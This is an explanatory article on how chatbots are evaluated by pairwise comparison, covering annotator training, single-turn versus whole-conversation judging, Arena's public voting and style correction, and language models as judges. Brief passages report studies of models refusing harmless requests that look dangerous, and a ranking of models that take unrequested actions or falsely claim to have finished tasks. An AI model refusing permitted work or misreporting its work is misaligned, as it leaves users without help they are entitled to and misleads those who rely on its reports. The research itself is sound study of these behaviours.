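Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking annotators at the end to guess which replies came from the new system. If annotators do better than chance, researchers can then check whether those who guessed correctly also favoured that system more. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, participants who could tell the language models' answers from the therapists' still rated the models higher, so recognising the source doesn't seem to explain the higher ratings.

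### What training can replace

Crowdworkers can match experts at labelling what an utterance does if researchers train and test them. *INSPIRED* (2020) is a collection of conversations in which one person recommends something to another. Two experts with linguistics training labelled the social strategies in 30 conversations and reached a kappa of 0.77. Crowdworkers then completed a tutorial and labelled ten conversations, including one that the experts had already labelled, which served as a test. In a trial where the experts had labelled all ten, workers who scored above 0.60 on the test conversation agreed with the experts at 0.77 on the other nine.

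Training works less well when the question is hard to define. Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed closely on whether a supporter tried to explore the other person's feelings (median kappa 0.76), but much less on whether the supporter communicated an understanding of them (0.29). Annotators have to infer whether a reply shows understanding, which is harder than seeing whether it asks a question.

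The crowdworkers who answered these two questions had an hour of training. Their agreement with the experts on exploring feelings was still only 0.51, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that training didn't close the gap. But the training was enough for a third question, whether the reply expressed warmth or concern. On that question, the workers' agreement with the experts' median rating was 0.70, while pairs of experts agreed with each other at only 0.35 to 0.56.

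Simplifying the task can also help. In *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search* (2023), crowdworkers annotating whole paragraphs agreed far less than experts did. When the researchers divided the work into single sentences, workers from the same platform agreed much more. Similarly, a single-turn study could highlight the earlier statements that matter for consistency, but this might lead annotators to notice contradictions they would otherwise miss.

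Taking part in chatbot studies isn't a substitute for training. Santhanam and Shaikh found that workers who had previously talked to chatbots in studies, like those who had evaluated them, were less consistent when rating replies on a six-point scale. The reliability of their coherence ratings was 0.44, compared with 0.82 for workers without this experience. When workers ranked replies, the figures were 0.67 and 0.68. This suggests that comparing replies instead of rating them reduces the problem, though the experienced workers had only taken part in earlier studies and weren't trained experts. Workers who spent longer than average on the task weren't clearly more consistent when ranking, after adjusting for group size.

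### Choosing annotators for each question

The right annotators depend on whether a question has an answer that people can check or asks what they like:

| Question | Suitable annotators | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue act | Trained crowdworkers | A plain definition of each act and test items labelled by experts |
| Consistency | Careful readers who took no part in the conversation | A definition of consistency and test items with contradictions |
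| Use of a persona | Careful readers | A short list of relevant facts and a test of whether they have read it |
| Personality trait | People trained to recognise the trait | A definition of both ends of the trait and practice examples |
| Overall preference | Many people similar to the chatbot's intended users | Blinding, but no training in what to prefer |

The evidence that annotators need not be experts is strongest for dialogue acts, because the crowdworkers in *INSPIRED* matched experts on a similar task. It is weaker for personality, where even Lotfi and colleagues' two prepared annotators agreed poorly on conscientiousness and neuroticism.

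For the first four questions, a few experts can write the definitions and label test items, then leave most of the judging to a larger group. This also limits the influence of any one expert's taste. If only experts are available, the researchers who built the systems shouldn't judge them without checking their verdicts against other people's, as Pang and colleagues did.

Some researchers ask experts to imagine being users. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), two researchers read 400 pairs of conversations and chose which system in each pair they would be more likely to come back to if they were the user. One of them had spent more than a year on a team in Amazon's Alexa chatbot competition, working mainly on user ratings. Such experience may help, but experts who imagine being users are predicting other people's preferences, and researchers can test those predictions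 only by asking some of those people.

Training users can't solve this problem either. If researchers teach them to prefer the replies that experts prefer, they will agree more with the experts but will no longer represent everyone else who uses the chatbot.

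## What does judging a single turn leave out?

A single-turn pairwise evaluation shows annotators one reply from each chatbot. Even annotators who closely resemble a chatbot's users therefore can't see faults that appear only across several replies, such as the repetition that Li and colleagues warn about.

### What a fixed context hides

When the context comes from a conversation between two people, neither chatbot wrote any of the earlier messages, so annotators can't see several kinds of fault:

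| Fault | What annotators would need to see |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Several replies by the same chatbot in one conversation |
| Self-contradiction | An earlier statement by the chatbot itself |
| Forgetting | A detail from much earlier, and a later message that depends on it |
| Drifting personality | Replies from the beginning and end of a long conversation |
| Failure to recover | The chatbot's own mistake, the user's reaction and the next reply |

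When a chatbot takes a person's place for one turn, its reply can still contradict what that person said earlier. A single turn therefore tests whether the chatbot can stay consistent with someone else's statements, but not whether it would stay consistent with its own.

Evaluators can catch some of a chatbot's forgetting by giving it longer contexts. Lee and colleagues found that DialoGPT ranked highest on several sets of single-message prompts, but only third of six chatbots on three-turn excerpts. People wrote both the prompts and the excerpts, so DialoGPT never had to continue a conversation that included its own earlier replies.

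### Winning every reply and losing the conversation

Suppose chatbot A responds to every message with a warm comment and then asks, "What do you love most about it?" Chatbot B's replies are plainer but sensible. If nobody has asked A's question yet in the conversation, annotators would rate A's reply 4.2 out of 5 and B's 3.8, so A would win every single-turn comparison, leaving noise aside.

In A's own conversations, the user hears the question again and again. If each repetition lowers the score of A's reply by 0.2 points, the scores are:

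| | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Average of ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in ten separate human conversations | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| A, in its own conversation | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| B, in either | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Chatbot A loses its lead by the third turn and is clearly worse over all ten. An annotator who judges many items may notice that A always asks the same question. But the question is new in each conversation, so the annotator has no good reason to mark A down for it. Researchers can check for this repetition with a program that counts how often a chatbot uses the same phrase in different contexts.

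### Recovering from mistakes

Contexts from human conversations never contain the chatbot's own earlier errors. This favours chatbots that do well only while a conversation is going well.

Suppose two chatbots each make a serious mistake in 5 percent of replies when everything before has made sense. One recovers immediately. The other builds on its mistake and stays confused until the conversation ends. With human contexts, the two look equally good. In its own ten-turn conversations, the first chatbot still gives bad replies 5 percent of the time, but the second does so far more often:

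1 − (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰) / 10 = 24%

One of Lee and colleagues' prompt sets comes from conversations between people and a chatbot, but each prompt is a single turn, so it leaves out anything that went wrong earlier. To test how well chatbots recover from mistakes, researchers could choose longer contexts in which a chatbot has made a mistake and the user has complained. Both systems would then have to repair the same mistake, though at least one of them would not have made it.

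### Why researchers still use fixed contexts

With a fixed context, both chatbots face the same task, whereas in separate conversations one may get a friendlier partner or an easier topic.

Researchers can also use a paired test when the context is identical, analysing the difference between the two replies to each context. Suppose the difficulty of the context and random noise each add a standard deviation of one point to a reply's score. The difference between two replies to separate contexts then has a variance of 4. When the replies share a context, its difficulty cancels and the variance falls to 2, so researchers need half as many pairs.

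Single-turn judgments are also quick. Lee and colleagues' crowdworkers took about a minute for ten comparisons, so 600 judgments took about an hour of work. Smith and colleagues collected an average of 324 whole-dialogue comparisons for each pair of chatbots and each question. Each set took about six hours, or 67 seconds per judgment. Fixed contexts are also easy to reuse, because researchers can give them to a new chatbot years later without recruiting people to talk to it.

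Lee and colleagues acknowledged that writing the next reply is an artificial task. They defended it partly by citing earlier work in which interactive evaluation needed thousands of conversations to give significant results. But ACUTE-Eval, which also uses whole conversations, separated many chatbots with about 100 conversations each. They also argued that many chatbots were really sentence-level language models, because they couldn't plan or reason. That argument was reasonable in 2020, but it doesn't fit current chatbots, which can work through long tasks.

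### Where the correlation of 0.6 comes from

Lee and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.6 between ratings of single turns and ratings of whole conversations. They attribute it to *A Dataset of Topic-Oriented Human-to-Chatbot Dialogues* (2018), which describes more than 2,500 conversations from the first round of ConvAI, a 2017 chatbot competition. Ten chatbots and 500 volunteers took part. *ConvAI Dataset of Topic-Oriented Human-to-Chatbot Dialogues* (Logacheva, Burtsev and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger collection from the same competition, with over 4,000 conversations and 1,000 volunteers.

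Volunteers discussed a short text with a chatbot. They could mark any of its replies as good or bad as they went, and they rated the whole conversation at the end. Someone who has just marked three replies as bad will probably remember this when rating the conversation, which raises the correlation between the two kinds of rating. Single-turn annotators judge replies in conversations they took no part in. Even a correlation of 0.6 means that ratings of turns account for only 36 percent of the variation in ratings of conversations.

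Finch, Finch and Choi (2021), in *What Went Wrong?*, give the number of good and bad marks in 2,459 of the ConvAI conversations:

| Rating of the conversation | Replies marked good | Replies marked bad | Share marked good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 406 | 1,371 | 23% |
| 2 | 726 | 1,168 | 38% |
| 3 | 720 | 623 | 54% |
| 4 | 1,262 | 320 | 80% |
| 5 | 783 | 111 | 88% |

Better conversations clearly had more good replies. But users liked nearly a quarter of the replies they marked in the worst conversations, and disliked one in eight of those they marked in the best. They left most replies unmarked, and the ones they marked may have been unusually good or bad.

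Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Engagement*, studied a situation closer to that of a single-turn annotator. They split 50 ConvAI conversations into 297 exchanges, each a message and a reply. Five crowdworkers rated how engaging each exchange was without seeing the rest of the conversation. An exchange's average rating correlated at 0.60 with the participants' rating of the conversation it came from. Lee and colleagues cite the same figure, but for a different measurement. When the researchers averaged all the exchanges in each conversation, the correlation rose to 0.85. Using only the best exchange gave 0.72, and using only the worst gave 0.49.

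However, half of the 50 conversations were between two people. If people scored three points higher than chatbots on both measures, and the two scores varied independently within each group with a standard deviation of 0.7, the overall correlation would be 0.82. Scores for exchanges could then be useful for telling people from chatbots but not for telling one chatbot from another.

Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022), in *What is wrong with you?*, found a much weaker link when they compared outsiders' judgments with users' ratings. Users talked to a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa and rated the conversation from 1 to 5. An experienced annotator later read each conversation, marked every reply as appropriate or not, and gave an overall rating. The average mark correlated at 0.50 with the annotator's own rating but only 0.16 with the user's. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that annotators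 and users differed because annotators could reread earlier turns that users may have forgotten, and because a transcript doesn't convey tone of voice.

A program also estimated how positive or negative the user sounded after each reply. The average of these estimates had a correlation of 0.38 with the user's rating, more than twice that of the annotator's marks. A single-turn comparison can't use this information because it ends before the user reacts.

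All these correlations compare conversations, not chatbots, so they don't show whether the chatbot with better individual replies also has better conversations. Averaging over many conversations would reduce random errors, but it wouldn't reveal that a chatbot repeats itself in every one.

### Five methods on the same chatbots

Smith and colleagues compared the methods more directly by using all of them on the same pairs of chatbots. Each pair included BlenderBot3B, a model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that they expected to be the better one. Its three opponents were related models:

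| Difference | Opponent |
|---|---|
| Length | The same model without its minimum reply length of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Size | A version with 90 million parameters |
| Fine-tuning | A model of the same size, trained on Reddit posts but not on the additional dialogue datasets |

In three of the five methods, workers chose between two replies at every turn of a live chat, two finished chats between people and bots, or two self-chats. In the other two, workers chatted with one chatbot at a time, marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, and then scored the conversation from 1 to 5.

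To compare these marks and scores with choices, Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew ratings for two chatbots at random and counted how often BlenderBot3B's was higher. Its win rates were:

| Difference | Question | Choice at every turn | Choice between human–bot chats | Choice between self-chats | Marks for each reply | Score for the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Preference | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
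| Length | Humanness | 79% | 77% | 83% | 52% | 59% |
| Length | Interestingness | 84% | 85% | 73% | 60% | 65% |
| Size | Preference | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Size | Humanness | 54% | 61% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| Size | Interestingness | 55% | 59% | 57% | 55% | 64% |
| Fine-tuning | Preference | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |
| Fine-tuning | Humanness | 93% | 54% | 61% | 62% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning | Interestingness | 85% | 59% | 64% | 60% | 70% |

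Choosing between replies at every turn worked best for detecting the difference made by fine-tuning. Smith and colleagues think this is because the Reddit model often gave replies that made little sense in context, which is obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation. People reading a finished chat may not notice, and people who chat with only one model have nothing to compare it with. Workers who preferred BlenderBot3B often explained their choice with words such as "follows" and "acknowledges".

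All three kinds of choice did much better than marks and scores on the length difference. Length is easy to compare when both chatbots' replies are side by side, especially over a whole conversation. But Smith and colleagues treat a higher win rate for BlenderBot3B as a sign of a more sensitive method. If workers like length for its own sake, some of the extra wins reflect that bias rather than greater sensitivity.

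No method separated the large and small models well. Scoring the conversation did best, at 60 to 66 percent, while choosing at every turn was close to 50 percent on all three questions. Smith and colleagues suggest that such small differences may be easier to see over a whole conversation.

### How much of the 93 percent comes from the counting

The figures for choosing at every turn count conversations won instead of individual choices. Smith and colleagues left out the first turn and counted each conversation as a win for the chatbot chosen more often in the other five. They picked this rule because it separated the chatbots best.

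On preference, BlenderBot3B won 80 percent of all individual choices against the Reddit model, and 82 percent without the first turn. If it had an 82 percent chance of winning each of five independent choices, it would win most of them in 96 percent of conversations. The rise from 82 to 93 percent could therefore come entirely from counting conversations instead of individual choices. Against the model with shorter replies, it won 63 percent of all choices, 67 percent without the first turn, and 74 percent of conversations.

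The sample was also small. The published preference percentages for the fine-tuning difference are consistent with a sample of 27 conversations, of which BlenderBot3B would have won 25. The 95 percent confidence interval for that win rate is about 76 to 99 percent, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the lead over whole-dialogue comparison. For the length difference, the two methods' results of 74 and 77 percent are too close to show which method is better.

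### Choosing in a live chat and choosing for a fixed context

Smith and colleagues didn't test single-turn pairwise evaluation with fixed contexts, so the 93 percent figure isn't evidence for that method. Their workers had written half of the conversation themselves and knew what they wanted from the next reply. An annotator with a fixed context has to read the conversation to work out what the speaker wanted.

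The earlier replies in a live comparison also come from chatbots, so they can contain chatbots' mistakes. However, the worker removes many of these by choosing the better reply at each turn. If a weak chatbot's reply is nonsense, the chat continues from the other chatbot's sensible reply. This method therefore also hides some of the damage a chatbot would do to its own conversation.

The live comparisons also show how much the result can depend on where the context ends. BlenderBot3B's win rates on preference were:

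| Difference | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 40% | 56% | 67% | 67% | 74% | 72% |
| Size | 26% | 56% | 51% | 54% | 38% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning | 70% | 78% | 74% | 89% | 81% | 89% |

A researcher who tested only opening messages would conclude that the small model was much better than the large one. Smith and colleagues found that this was because the large model began with "Hi" or "Hello" less often. The large model's advantage over its other two opponents grew as the conversation went on. A single-turn study could detect such changes by using contexts of several lengths and reporting the results for each length separately.

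### Problems with whole conversations

Reading two conversations takes time, and readers may not give every turn equal weight. Smith and colleagues found that workers' final scores were generally more closely related to marks for later replies than to marks for earlier ones. Those workers had just finished chatting, so the last replies were fresh in their minds. Psychologists have also found that early impressions can strongly influence people's judgments. Readers may therefore judge a chatbot less harshly for its worst mistake if it comes in the middle rather than at the end.

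The other speaker also influences what the chatbot says. A chatbot has much more to respond to when its partner is talkative than when they just answer "ok". ACUTE-Eval shows the other speaker in grey, but that doesn't remove their influence. Using many partners for each chatbot balances out the differences between partners on average.

Self-chat avoids differences between human partners, but each chatbot then has a partner with its own weaknesses. The Hugging Face model that came last in Li and colleagues' self-chats did reasonably well with people:

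| Opponent | Hugging Face's win rate, human–bot chats | Hugging Face's win rate, self-chats |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition-controlled model | 54% | 42% |
| Competition baseline | 55% | 26% |
| Inquisitive model | 51% | 25% |

The people talking to the chatbot had apparently kept the conversation on track. It did fail in self-chat, but most users would rarely see that failure because they don't respond like a copy of the chatbot.

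A chatbot could also do too well in self-chat by reciting conversations from its training data. Li and colleagues checked for this by counting how often a message and its reply both came directly from the training set. The share was below 1 percent for the best chatbot and about 10 percent for the inquisitive model, which opened nearly every conversation with the same greeting and answer.

Smith and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both approaches by mixing one choice from a live chat with every five choices between self-chats. On preference, the mixture gave 80 percent for length, 54 percent for size and 69 percent for fine-tuning. It kept most of the strength of self-chats on length, but its fine-tuning result was only 3 points above that of self-chats and far below the 93 percent from live chats.

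### Stronger chatbots and longer conversations

All the chatbots in these comparisons date from 2022 or earlier, so the results can't show how much judging single turns differs from judging whole conversations for current chatbots. Better chatbots should make fewer mistakes, but testing them on a context written by people still can't show how they deal with the mistakes they do make.

When chatbots make fewer mistakes, the gap may just appear later in the conversation. If a chatbot makes a serious mistake in 5 percent of replies, the chance of at least one in ten turns is about 40 percent. At 0.5 percent, the chance in ten turns falls to about 5 percent, but in 100 turns it is still about 39 percent. Whole-dialogue comparisons of six or ten turns would also miss most of these rarer mistakes, so finding them requires reading much longer conversations.

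## How do public votes and model judges use the same comparison today?

Researchers still compare two answers at a time, but hired annotators now make only some of the choices. On public voting sites, anyone can ask a question and pick the better answer. In many studies, a language model picks instead, and a few people check a sample of its choices.

### Public voting on Arena

The best-known voting site started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. According to Contrary Research, which analyses companies for investors, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote and ignores any later votes on the same pair.

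Voters have an advantage over annotators in a single-turn study because they wrote the request themselves and know what they wanted from the reply. But nobody else judges the same pair, so the votes can't show how often people agree.

The site collects far more judgments than a research group could pay for. By September 2025 it had over 3.5 million votes on more than 400 models. If those votes were spread evenly, each model would have about 17,500, but each pair of models would have only about 44. The ranking therefore depends on the Bradley-Terry model to combine results against different opponents. Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries when it changed its name, so the votes reflect many tastes and needs.

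In exchange, researchers lose control over the question and the annotators. One voter may reward a correct answer and another a friendly one, and both votes count equally. If someone votes for a wrong answer, the vote doesn't show whether they missed the error or didn't mind it.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar public ranking in which users compare models during ongoing chats. After a vote, the site encourages but doesn't require the user to continue with the winning model. This is closer to the interactive per-turn comparison that Smith and colleagues tested.

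### Adjusting the ranking for length and formatting

The research group behind Chatbot Arena introduced a correction for style in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Like a simple correction for length, it uses logistic regression, but it covers all the models at once and also counts headers, lists and bold passages. For length, the calculation starts from the relative difference:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

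A 20-token gap is a difference of 0.02 on this measure for replies of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for replies of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalised the differences to make the effects comparable. The estimated effect was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a reply that is one unit longer would win about 56 percent of votes between equally strong models.

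Lists seemed to matter more when the regression left out length, with an effect of 0.111. Most of that effect apparently arose because replies with lists were longer.

The correction changed some ranks considerably. These models are now old, but three of them shared sixth place before the correction and ended up far apart:

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
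|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

As LMSYS acknowledges, the correction may still treat some of a reply's quality as style.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) added emojis and tone to the correction. A language model classified each chatbot's tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies won 64 percent of votes against neutral ones. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, winning 54 percent, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. These win rates don't account for differences in the models' strength. In the regression, which accounts for those differences, length still had by far the largest effect, at 0.238, and emojis had almost none.

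### Criticism of the ranking

Correcting for style can't fix a ranking if some companies get more attempts than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena allowed a few companies to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of votes.

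Part of this advantage comes from chance. If ten versions are equally good and their scores have independent errors of the same size, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. More votes would reduce that error. But if the versions really differ, a company can still choose the one that best suits the voters' tastes, and rivals that submit only one version can't.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites the same research for a second problem. The site showed proprietary models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, which gave their developers more data for tuning them to the site. *Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive replies are to typical users with typical questions, not how models perform in long, important tasks. The limitation on long tasks applies to any comparison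 of short exchanges, but how much persuasiveness matters depends more on the request, since a voter can run code to see whether it works.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in the subject, argues that voters don't check facts. In one of its examples, the winning reply claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, but the rectangular pan has almost twice the area. One example can't show how often this happens, but Hosking and colleagues also found that crowdworkers missed many errors in confident replies.

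The style correction partly addresses the criticism about length and formatting. On fairness, LMArena promised in 2025 to always be neutral, open and community-driven, but that general promise leaves unclear how much private testing affects the scores.

*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Arena has sold evaluations to AI developers and other businesses since September 2025, so its customers can include companies whose models it ranks. In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. It has also added a narrower ranking that covers whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task.

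### Language models as judges

A model judge gets the same context, pair of replies and question as a human annotator. It can answer thousands of times at low cost, and researchers can easily repeat each comparison with the replies in the opposite order.

*MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) tested a system that writes supportive replies to people in distress, using 798 Reddit posts. Three language models compared its replies with those of other systems. Each judge saw every pair of replies three times in each order, giving 4,788 verdicts per judge for each comparison between two systems. The three judges gave about 244,000 verdicts over all 17 comparisons, compared with 900 in the study by Liu and colleagues.

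All six verdicts on a pair still reflect one judge's preferences, and the judges sometimes differed widely. In one comparison, the new system won 62 percent of one judge's verdicts, 83 percent of another's and 86 percent of the third's.

The judges also declared ties in at most 0.4 percent of verdicts in any comparison, while Liu and colleagues' annotators did so in half of theirs. Han and colleagues asked five people with graduate training in psychology and 50 people seeking support to rate replies from 1 to 5 and rank them. Both groups preferred the new system overall. This supports the judges' general conclusion, but it doesn't show how often a judge and a person would choose the same reply from a pair.

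### Much of the disagreement is about ties

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested whether safety training makes models less helpful, and whether this effect is larger in languages other than English. They compared four models with versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed, using harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). GPT-5-mini judged which reply was more helpful, and the researchers checked individual verdicts.

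Three native speakers, one per language, then judged about 100 pairs each without seeing the model's verdicts:

| Language | Pairs | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa | Same winner when neither declared a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98 | 77.6% | 0.657 | 93.0% |
| Korean | 98 | 76.5% | 0.627 | 87.8% |
| Chinese | 96 | 77.1% | 0.646 | 89.6% |

The person and the model gave different verdicts on 67 of the 292 pairs. They chose opposite winners on only 20 of these. On the other 47, one chose a winner and the other declared a tie.

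The published figures also imply that they both declared a tie on 47 pairs. So they agreed only half the time when at least one declared a tie, compared with 90 percent of the time when both chose a winner.

Yoon and colleagues say that in the 47 disagreements about ties, both sides favoured the same reply and differed only on whether its lead was large enough to declare a winner. The verdicts can't show this, because a person who declares a tie hasn't said which reply is slightly better. Leaving out ties also removes many of the hardest pairs, so the 88 to 93 percent agreement applies only to pairs where both sides saw a clear difference.

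Different standards for a tie can lower agreement even when two annotators see exactly the same differences. Suppose one declares a tie on the closest 50 percent of pairs and the other on only the closest 10 percent, and A and B win equally often in the rest. They never choose opposite winners, but they give the same verdict on only 60 percent of pairs:

10% (both tie) + 50% (both choose the same winner) = 60%

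Chance agreement is 27.5 percent, so kappa is only 0.45. The same problem can arise between two people. Researchers can reduce it by telling annotators how small a difference must be to count as a tie, and can report disagreements about ties separately from opposite choices.

The model used a five-level scale while the native speakers chose between A, B and a tie, which may have added to their disagreement. The study used only one native speaker per language, so it is unclear whether a second would have agreed with the first more often than the model did.

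Differences in length accounted for part of the result. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, about two-thirds of the total, the extra loss of helpfulness outside English fell from 19.3 to 13.3 percentage points for one model and from 10.9 to 8.0 for another.

### Following instructions is easier to judge than quality

*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) compared stories that models wrote after receiving all the requirements at once with stories they wrote as the requirements arrived one by one. For each of 30 pairs, a model and one human reviewer chose which story followed the requirements better and which was better written overall.

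| | Following requirements | Overall writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Model and reviewer agreed on A, B or a tie | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.544 | 0.078 |
| Model gave the same verdict in the opposite order | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Some requirements are easy to check, such as whether a story includes a particular phrase, but overall quality depends on how much a reader values plot, style and originality. The difference in agreement is only seven pairs, though, so chance could explain it.

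The model was slightly more consistent about quality than about requirements, even though it agreed with people less about quality. A judge can be consistent without matching readers' preferences, so swapping the order of the responses tests for position bias but doesn't show whether the judge is right.

People also disagreed with each other about quality. In a separate part of the study, three people scored 100 stories from 1 to 5, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.04 for originality to 0.23 for craft. Yet their average scores correlated with the automatic scores at 0.44 for originality and 0.62 for craft. A model judge may therefore predict the average opinion of several readers fairly well while often disagreeing with any one of them, which a check with one person per pair can't reveal.

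Narrow questions can still be hard for model judges. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) tested model judges on 600 whole dialogues that people had labelled for specific faults. Even strong judges did not reliably detect lack of empathy, poor common sense or irrelevance. These faults are narrower than overall quality, but detecting them still requires understanding what the situation calls for.

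### Do model judges do better when they choose?

In *MENLO*, eight models scored replies, and the researchers used the scores to work out which reply in each pair won or whether they tied. The models never chose between the replies directly. The results matched the human ratings for 41 percent of pairs on average when the models saw one reply at a time, and for 57 percent when they saw both. Every model improved by at least 10 percentage points.

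In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) had twelve models judge replies to hateful messages, both by scoring one reply at a time and by choosing between two. They converted the scores into choices by counting the higher-scoring reply as the winner and equal scores as a tie. Neither format produced significantly better agreement with experts, whether the two replies answered the same message (p = 0.073) or different ones (p = 0.188).

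Models varied widely around the average. Some gave every reply the same score, so all their pairs became ties and their kappa was 0. A model that used more of the scale could do better by scoring replies than by choosing between them. On coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the strongest judges, had a kappa of 0.35 with the experts when it scored and 0.25 when it chose, a significant difference.

The comparison may also favour scoring, because the experts only scored replies, and the same conversion turned their scores into choices. About half of the pairs of replies to the same hateful message became ties. On coherence, 95 percent of the experts' scores were 1 or 2 out of 5, so many ties may hide differences that an expert would have noticed with both replies side by side. A judge that notices such a difference and chooses a winner is counted as wrong. Asking experts to choose between replies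 directly would be a fairer test.

Model judges also agreed with each other more than with the experts. On coherence, two of them reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other when choosing between replies to the same message, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the experts. Models may share preferences that people don't have, so adding more model judges can't replace a check against human choices.
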